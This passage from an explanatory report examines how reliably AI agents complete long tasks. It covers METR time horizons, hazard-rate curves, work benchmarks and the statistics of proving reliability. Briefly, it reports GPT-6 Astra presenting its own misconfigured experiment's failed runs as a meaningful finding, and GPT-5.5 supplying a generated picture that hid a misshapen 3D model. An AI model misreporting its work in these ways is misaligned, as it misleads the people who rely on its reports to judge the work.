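Horizons also seem to be much shorter on the work that AI companies give their own agents. Faisal cites Ramez Naam, an author and investor who analyzed internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or about 5 and 11 hours. How each company defines a task and a success may explain part of this difference, but a factor of 30 or more is hard to explain that way alone. Everyday work often lacks the complete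 instructions and clear test of success that METR's tasks have.

### Some tasks always fail and others never do

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might always solve the same half of two-hour tasks, or it might solve each of them half the time. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

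This makes GPT-5 more likely to repeat a success than its average success rate suggests. If it passed half its runs on the tasks with mixed results, then after succeeding once at a randomly chosen task, it would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at it again. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run on every task, the chance of repeating a success would also be 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. Based on METR's curve, the figure would be about 60% if success depended only on task length and chance. Tasks of the same length evidently vary greatly in difficulty for AI, so an agent's record on a particular kind of task predicts its success there better than its time horizon does.

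Nguyen and Fithian also estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale as METR does. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. A model therefore needs to improve much less to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from older models, whose horizons fall in the flat part of the curve.

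### If the risk of failure stays constant

The simplest explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer is that an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in each minute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out what this would imply in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

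The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of task length, given none so far. Ord measures length in the time a person would need, as METR does. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ, and let S(t) be the chance that the agent has made no fatal error by time t. Over a short further stretch Δt, the agent loses a fraction λΔt of its remaining chance:

$$S(t + \Delta t) = S(t)\,(1 - \lambda \Delta t)$$

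As Δt shrinks towards zero, this becomes the equation for radioactive decay:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The 50% horizon is the time at which S equals one half, which is T₅₀ = ln 2/λ. Writing S in terms of T₅₀ gives

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would succeed at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work half the time can't do two days' work as reliably. If the second day's work depends on the first, the agent must succeed on both days, and it has a one in four chance of doing so.

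Setting S equal to any other success rate p gives the horizon at that rate:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32, or about 1/3 |
| 90% | 0.15, or about 1/7 |
| 99% | 1/69 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 |

An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks of a given length would complete three such stretches in a row 51% of the time (0.8³), so its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, must be about three times its 80% horizon. Above 99%, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

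If the hazard rate were constant, an agent's risk of failing in the next minute would not depend on how far it had already got. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps, every step had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a bad one.

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of about a quarter, but the results were noisy enough that the true ratio could have been the predicted third. The prediction is harder to believe now, because the six newer models have ratios between about a quarter and a tenth. METR's method exaggerates the difference between the two horizons, but when METR adjusted Opus 4.6's results for errors in the human times, using several different curves, the 80% horizon was still only between a sixth and a fifth of the 50% horizon.

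People depart from the constant-hazard curve even further. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord noticed the difference but understated it by giving the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.

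### If the risk falls as the task goes on

Gus Hamilton, whose estimates for people and models appeared earlier, replaced the constant hazard rate with one that can rise or fall during a task. He used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out. It adds a shape number, k, to the constant-hazard formula:

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k} \qquad \text{hazard}(t) = k\lambda(\lambda t)^{k-1}$$

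If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls with time.

Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were close to 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task, compared with about a third at the human value of 0.37.

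In February 2026, Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all. He was persuaded because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a formula with an extra number always fits the data at least as well.

The Weibull curve also accounts for the short 80% horizons. Its horizon at success rate p is

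$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh (0.15) of the 50% horizon, which is within the measured range of a tenth to a quarter. The table shows how the success rate would change with task length under each assumption.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
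|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a declining hazard rate, an agent succeeds more often than Ord first expected on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but less often on shorter ones. A user who wants high reliability therefore has to choose much shorter tasks.

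Newer models have a lower risk of failure throughout a task, but k has hardly changed. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because its 50% horizon was much more impressive than its 80% horizon. He was puzzled to find that its estimated k was similar to that of other models. He suspects that there is too little data on any one model to be sure.

Zhao's proof showed that the decline doesn't establish that agents get safer as they work. Ord had raised another possible cause in his 2025 paper, that some tasks are much riskier per minute than others. Agents would fail the risky tasks early, so the longest runs would mostly be on safe ones.

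GPT-5's repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks explain at least part of the decline. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, six runs at a task as long as the 50% horizon would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs all had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. An agent may therefore get through the first hour of a job just because the job suits it.

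### What the curves imply for 99% success

The three curves give similar success rates for tasks near the 50% horizon but very different ones for short tasks. The next table extends each curve to 99% success. The constant-hazard figures use only the model's 50% horizon, while the logistic and Weibull curves pass through both its 50% and 80% horizons.

| Model | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
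|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 15 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

These figures are calculated from METR's published horizons, and small changes in method alter them greatly. If Opus 4.6 had the slope that METR fitted to all models together, its logistic figure would rise from 19 seconds to about two minutes. The logistic and Weibull columns differ by only a factor of two or three because both curves pass through the same two points. According to Ord, when Hamilton fitted each curve to the data separately, the Weibull 99% horizon was about a twentieth of the logistic one.

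The data don't show which curve is right. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it a more plausible account of how agents fail. He concludes that 99% horizons, which he considers necessary for much useful work, are "deeply uncertain".

Neither curve should be trusted this far from the measurements. For METR's testers, the Weibull curve with k at 0.37 gives a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, too short for a person to read the question. A more realistic curve might level off just below 100%, because people and models both occasionally make mistakes on trivial tasks. METR tried a ceiling of 99.5%, based loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With that ceiling, no task would be short enough for 99.9% success, so there would be no 99.9% horizon.

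METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one accurately, it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Faults in the tasks would also strongly affect the result, since one broken task in 100 would reduce a perfect model's score to 99%. Many of these short tasks would fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that length has little to do with difficulty.

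METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. The stability of k supports this, because every horizon grows by the same factor if the curve keeps its shape. But someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know the current length of the 99% horizon, not just its growth rate. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, even the constant-hazard curve, the most generous of the three, puts its 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. The same curve gives three and a half minutes at 99.9%, the reliability that Rabanser and colleagues want for unattended, high-stakes work.

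## How well does AI do across office and remote work?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they can't measure how well AI does other computer work. Scores on broader tests vary widely. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, completed 41.3% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. In a survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), experienced workers judged 60% of AI models' written answers good enough to use without edits, although the newest of those models was more than a year older than Fable 5.2. The tests differ in how much work each task requires, how the work is graded and which tasks are left out, and each of these differences can change a score by tens of percentage points.

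### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project at least as well as the professional who was paid to do it. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, according to the center's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says the team started with 550 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240, which cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

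Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts are sound. When the index launched, 2.5% of the best agent's projects passed, and two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

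| Agent | Date of result | Automation rate | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | Human evaluators at Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% | Human evaluators at Scale Labs |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | Human evaluators at Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | Human evaluators at Scale Labs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Human evaluators at Scale Labs |
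| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% each | Published by Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | Published by Anthropic |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Comparing them with the earlier figures assumes that people judged the work in both cases. This matters because when the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 more than twice the scores that people did.

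Part of the rise comes from better tools and higher spending limits. By mid-2026 the Center was running each model in a scaffold that programmers use every day, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent them back for changes. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in the first tests to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because Anthropic charges more for that model's output. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold, so the near doubling between them is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

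Chance also affects the scores, because there are only 240 projects. Opus 4.8's 8.3% is 20 projects and GPT-5.5's 6.3% is 15, too small a difference to rank them. Fable 5.2's 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points, so the gain since mid-2026 is much too large to be luck. Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that this earlier figure covered only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test.

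If every attempt had used the full $150 cap, each accepted project from Fable 5 would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with the professionals' average price of $633. That is an upper limit, because the Center set the cap high enough for most attempts to finish below it. At a success rate of 41.3%, the limit would be $363. Neither figure includes the client's time checking the files or the cost of hiring someone to redo the failures.

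In the first tests, Scale Labs classed 46% of the failures as poor-quality work and 36% as incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. About 18% involved corrupt files or the wrong format, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes mostly involved sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and data retrieval.

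The newer models' failures are less crude. One project was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring, with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the metal prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. Another project was to produce a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture, but it came from an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model. The Center published Fable 5's work on three projects as examples and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

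The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, physical labour, or a long wait to see results, such as improving a website's position in search results. Its score would cover only half the job of a freelancer who spends half the week finding out what clients want. Outsiders can't check most of the projects, because the team keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks for faults, labels the index "Not enough info" in its catalogue.

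### Short written answers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the MIT survey. It covers far more occupations than the Remote Labor Index, but each of its tasks takes much less work. They built the survey in four steps.

1. They took 18,786 tasks from O*NET and had GPT-4 pick those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. It kept 11,768, or 63%.

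2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task in about 150 words. Every example had to contain all the information needed and call for a written answer.

3. They gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and limited the answers to 700 words.

4. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic, then rated five models' answers to it. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

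The workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see it. By July 2026, Mertens and colleagues had over 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Usable without edits and at least minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 or more | Usable without edits and at least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits and better than an average worker's | 27% |

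The share of usable answers varied by about 19 points across O*NET's job families.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
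| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

AI does best in repair work, with a 69% success rate. That rate covers only written tasks, such as a mechanic's paperwork and advice, because the screening had already removed the repairs themselves.

The 60% figure averages old and new models of all sizes, so it understates what the best ones could do even when the survey began. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Models from late 2026 would presumably do better, but the survey has not tested any.

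In other ways, the figure may overstate how well AI does. Workers judged each answer by reading it, without sending it to a customer or building anything from it. An experienced administrator can recognise a sensible letter but may not notice a wrong number that would cause trouble later. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. This removes careless raters, but careful raters could still miss some mistakes.

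### Tasks from working offices

Tasks in OpenAI's GDPval require more than a short text but less than most freelance projects. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5's score of 39%, cited earlier, counts ties as passes and dates from 2025. It is too old to compare with results from late 2026, when Fable 5.2 scored 16 times as high on the Remote Labor Index as the best agent a year earlier.

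OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures how well agents do the work of the company's own employees. In October 2026, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a new model learns. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The success rates for these two kinds of task, at the same company in the same month, differ by 54 points.

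According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changed during the year. If they learned to pass on only the work that suits agents, the rate would have risen even with no improvement in the models. The 46% also doesn't measure how well agents would do on the tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

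In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and held them to the standard it sets for its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

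A high score for individual requirements can be misleading. For example, when Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report with that mistake might still meet most requirements for structure and clarity, but its main conclusion would be wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard for Epoch's employees.

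Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses programs to grade agents' output against a hidden reference. Its 122 public tasks come from 55 industries and include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and extracting figures from a company's annual report. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9% of the tasks fully completed.

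### Why the results differ so widely

| Measure | What the AI must produce | Who judges | Pass mark | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Human evaluators, at least up to Fable 5 | As good as the professional's work | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A professional task with a checkable result | Programs with hidden references | Fully complete | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026) |
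| Epoch's tasks | Work that Epoch's staff do | Epoch, using its requirements for staff | Every requirement met | No task passed (six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Work that researchers hand over | OpenAI's own estimate | Success without human help | 25% to 79%, depending on the work (October 2026) |
| GDPval | A piece of professional work | Experts | At least as good as the professional's work | 39% (GPT-5, 2025) |
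| MIT survey | A text of up to 700 words | Workers in the occupation | Usable without edits | 60% (average of 41 models released up to August 2025) |

A single model's results vary almost as widely as this, so differences between the models can't explain the spread. GPT-6 Astra completed about 21% of the Remote Labor Index projects and 42.6% of Agents' Last Exam. It met 65% of Epoch's requirements but produced no acceptable piece of work. Snorkel AI lists it at 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

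The amount of work in each task explains part of the difference. A client who orders a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of pictures will reject the project if any of them is unusable. If a project has five parts and an agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete only 33% of such projects. Each task in the MIT survey covers one part and includes all the information needed, so the model doesn't have to search through files or ask anyone what they meant.

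File types and software matter too. Every answer in the MIT survey is text, the medium that language models handle best. The Remote Labor Index includes 72 file types, such as 3D models, video and engineering drawings, and agents must operate the programs that produce them. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use one of current agents' weakest skills. For example, an agent may be able to describe a good ring but unable to shape one in a 3D program.

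A stricter pass mark can lower the score even when the work stays the same. Raising the standard from "minimally sufficient" to "better than an average worker" lowers the MIT figure from 60% to 27%. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with credit for partly completed tasks and 45.9% without it. In software, METR found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Code can pass every test and still lack the documentation or tidy structure that a colleague would expect.

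Excluding tasks can raise or lower a score. Mertens and colleagues removed the 37% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 rated as offering little scope for saving time. If AI failed every one of those, the 60% success rate would fall to about 38% of all O*NET tasks (0.63 × 60%). Even that figure would be too high, because most of the tasks they kept are only partly text and the survey tested only the written part. Epoch's selection lowered its score instead. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work, but the success doesn't count towards the score.

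These choices can reverse the ranking of fields. In the MIT survey, legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, well below production work (67.9%) and sales (62.6%). On Snorkel AI's business benchmarks, Gemini 4 Argon completed 46.0% of legal tasks but only 19.5% of manufacturing tasks and 18.4% of revenue operations tasks, which support a company's sales. The survey tests what factory and sales workers can write in a few hundred words, while Snorkel's manufacturing tasks require an agent to combine scattered evidence from the plant floor, engineers and suppliers. A claim that AI is better at law than at manufacturing, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of each job the test included.

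### Three curves for longer tasks

METR found that success falls steeply as software tasks get longer. The MIT survey covers a similar range, from under a minute to over a week, and found a much gentler decline. With T as the time a person needs in minutes, the fitted curve for answers that are at least minimally sufficient is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T$$

where p is the success rate. The curve falls from about 67% on 15-minute tasks to 53% on 40-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

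To show how much this matters, the next table applies each slope to an imaginary model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Task length | METR's slope | MIT's slope | No slope, as on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 82% | 66% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 34% | 53% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 47% | 60% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave" and the shallow pattern a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, improving models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a particular length to almost always succeeding, which could surprise the people who do those tasks. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of every length, so workers have more warning.

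They considered several possible reasons why their curve is shallower than METR's (a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08). METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always complete, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed its slope (−0.99). Averaging many models together can flatten a curve, but most of the individual models' curves in the survey were shallow too. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could also flatten it, but to produce the whole difference, the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, more than twice the typical difference between METR's testers.

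Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks usually have one correct result, such as a repaired program, while a sales plan can be good in many ways. In their own survey, the format of the test seems to matter more than the field. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, barely steeper than the average for all jobs. The curve seems to be steeper when AI has to build software that runs than when it writes about software for a human reader.

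OpenAI's research tasks fit this pattern. In October, success fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so doubling the length cut the odds of success by 37%. Doubling the length cut the odds by about a third for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, but by only 8% on MIT's curve. Two groups of tasks aren't enough to establish a curve, and researchers may give agents different kinds of work at different lengths. Still, OpenAI's agents had to carry out the work, not just write about it, and their success fell about as steeply as in METR's results.

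A simple model shows how two tests can have such different slopes. Suppose a task that takes a person time T contains N steps that depend on one another, and a fatal mistake in any of them ruins the result. Let the number of steps grow with task length as

$$N = N_0 T^{\gamma}$$

where N₀ is a constant and γ sets how quickly longer tasks add dependent steps. An AI system succeeds if it gets through all N steps before its first fatal mistake. Mertens and colleagues assume that the number of steps it can manage varies from attempt to attempt, following a logistic distribution on a logarithmic scale with spread σ. The slope of the success curve is then

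$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

The curve is shallow if longer tasks add few dependent steps, or if the system's performance varies greatly for other reasons. A person might spend a week on a report because there is a lot to read, even though each page doesn't depend on the one before, while in a large program an early mistake can break everything after it. The slope alone can't show which explanation is right, since a small γ and a large σ have the same effect. Mertens and colleagues don't rely on this model for their results.

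The survey's design probably also flattens its curve. A worker may say that a task takes 40 hours, but the AI receives a summary of about 150 words with the necessary information already gathered. This removes much of what makes the task long for a person. Mertens and colleagues point out that the limit on answer length could have the opposite effect, because it would do the most harm on tasks that need a long document. They doubt it mattered much, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

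On the Remote Labor Index, how long a project takes a person has little to do with how difficult it is for AI. Transcribing a piece of music or playing through a video game to find faults can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current agents. A digital painting may take an artist hours and a model minutes. However, the evidence that success rates stay flat as projects get longer is limited, because it comes from models that completed between 6% and 16% of the projects, or at most about 38 successes across all lengths. Fable 5.2 has completed many more projects, so its results would be stronger evidence.

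### The problem with a single time horizon

A time horizon can be almost meaningless when success declines slowly with task length. On MIT's fitted curve for all 41 models, success is 50% for tasks of about 100 hours but reaches 80% only for tasks of less than three seconds, far shorter than any in the survey. Depending on the success rate they choose, readers could conclude that AI can do more than two weeks of office work or none at all. For the recent models METR measured, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of only four to ten.

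If an agent's success rate doesn't change with project length, there may be no horizon to report. An agent that completes 41% of projects at every length has no 50% horizon. If that rate rose to 51% at every length, its horizon would become infinite.

Growth in the horizon is just as hard to interpret. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the leading models they tested could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates for software. Yet over the same period of improvement, the failure rate was falling at a pace that would halve it in 2.2 to 2.8 years. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, even a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task that models can complete 50% of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

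METR doesn't claim that its software horizon applies to all work. When it studied other fields, it found that their horizons had also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If software had a horizon of ten hours, another field might have one of six minutes. Mertens and colleagues note that METR did not report how steeply success rates fell in each field as tasks got longer, so two fields with the same 50% horizon could have very different success rates on short tasks.

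A single success rate for all office work has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many tasks of each kind the test includes. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would be a poor guide for a manager there deciding which work to hand over, because an agent that watches training runs succeeds far more often and one that writes inference code fails three times out of four.

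## How much evidence does it take to prove reliability, and what does driving show?

Before leaving a kind of work to an AI agent, a manager needs evidence that the agent does that work reliably. The amount of evidence rises steeply with the reliability required. Suppose an airline's agent handles 300 refund requests without a mistake. An agent that gets 1% of requests wrong would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 300 requests therefore support only the claim that the agent is at least 99% reliable.

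### The rule of three

If an agent has the same chance q of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three in statistics, showing 99% reliability takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 3,000. It would take 300,000 to show 99.999%, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues want for unattended, high-stakes work.

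Each failure raises the bound. With one failure, the bound is the value of q at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%, which is about 4.7/n.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on failure rate | Trials needed to show 99% | Trials needed to show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

If the agent makes its first mistake on the 300th request, the bound rises from 1% to 1.6%, and the airline needs about 170 more clean requests to bring it back to 1%. The airline can't restart the count, because almost any agent will eventually produce a clean run of 300.

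Requiring a test run with no mistakes also rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent with 99.5% reliability makes half as many mistakes as a 99% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 requests without a mistake. A longer test that allows a few mistakes rejects fewer of these agents but costs more.

Most agent benchmarks are too small to support claims of this kind. The next table shows what a perfect score would establish if each task were attempted once.

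| Test | Tasks | Reliability a perfect score would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work | 11 | 76% |
| τ-bench airline tasks without known errors | 26 | 89% |
| Agents' Last Exam, public tasks | 122 | 97.6% |
| GAIA questions in the Princeton study | 165 | 98.2% |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 98.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 98.8% |

None of them could establish 99%, which is one reason METR publishes no 99% horizon.

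### Why more trials may add little

Running each task ten times produces ten times as many results, but much less than ten times the evidence about new tasks. An agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again, so the extra runs mostly repeat what the first one showed. With m runs on each of n tasks, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the standard correction gives an effective sample of

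$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 240 tasks run ten times with a correlation of 0.5, the 2,400 results are worth about 436 independent ones.

Failures can also cluster because every copy of an agent has the same flaws. Suppose an airline's agent always mishandles one rare type of fare, which makes up 0.02% of requests. The agent could easily complete 3,000 requests without a mistake, and the airline would be right to conclude that its error rate was below 0.1%. If the airline then puts that fare on sale and its share of requests rises to 5%, the error rate also rises to 5%, and the new mistakes all happen during the sale.

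Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on the reliability of computer systems whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this sort of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, a new version of the model resets the count to zero. Engineers may have good reasons to carry over some of the old evidence, but they can't use the rule of three to work out how much.

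### The miles needed to match human drivers

The numbers become enormous when failures are very rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance R of completing a mile without a death was 99.9999989%. For a confidence level C, the number of failure-free miles required is

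$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999999891} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Those miles would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes longer, especially if the improvement is small. Let H be the human failure rate and A the fraction by which the cars improve on it. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

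$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,(1-A)}{A^2 H}$$

| Outcome | US rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. The human death rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

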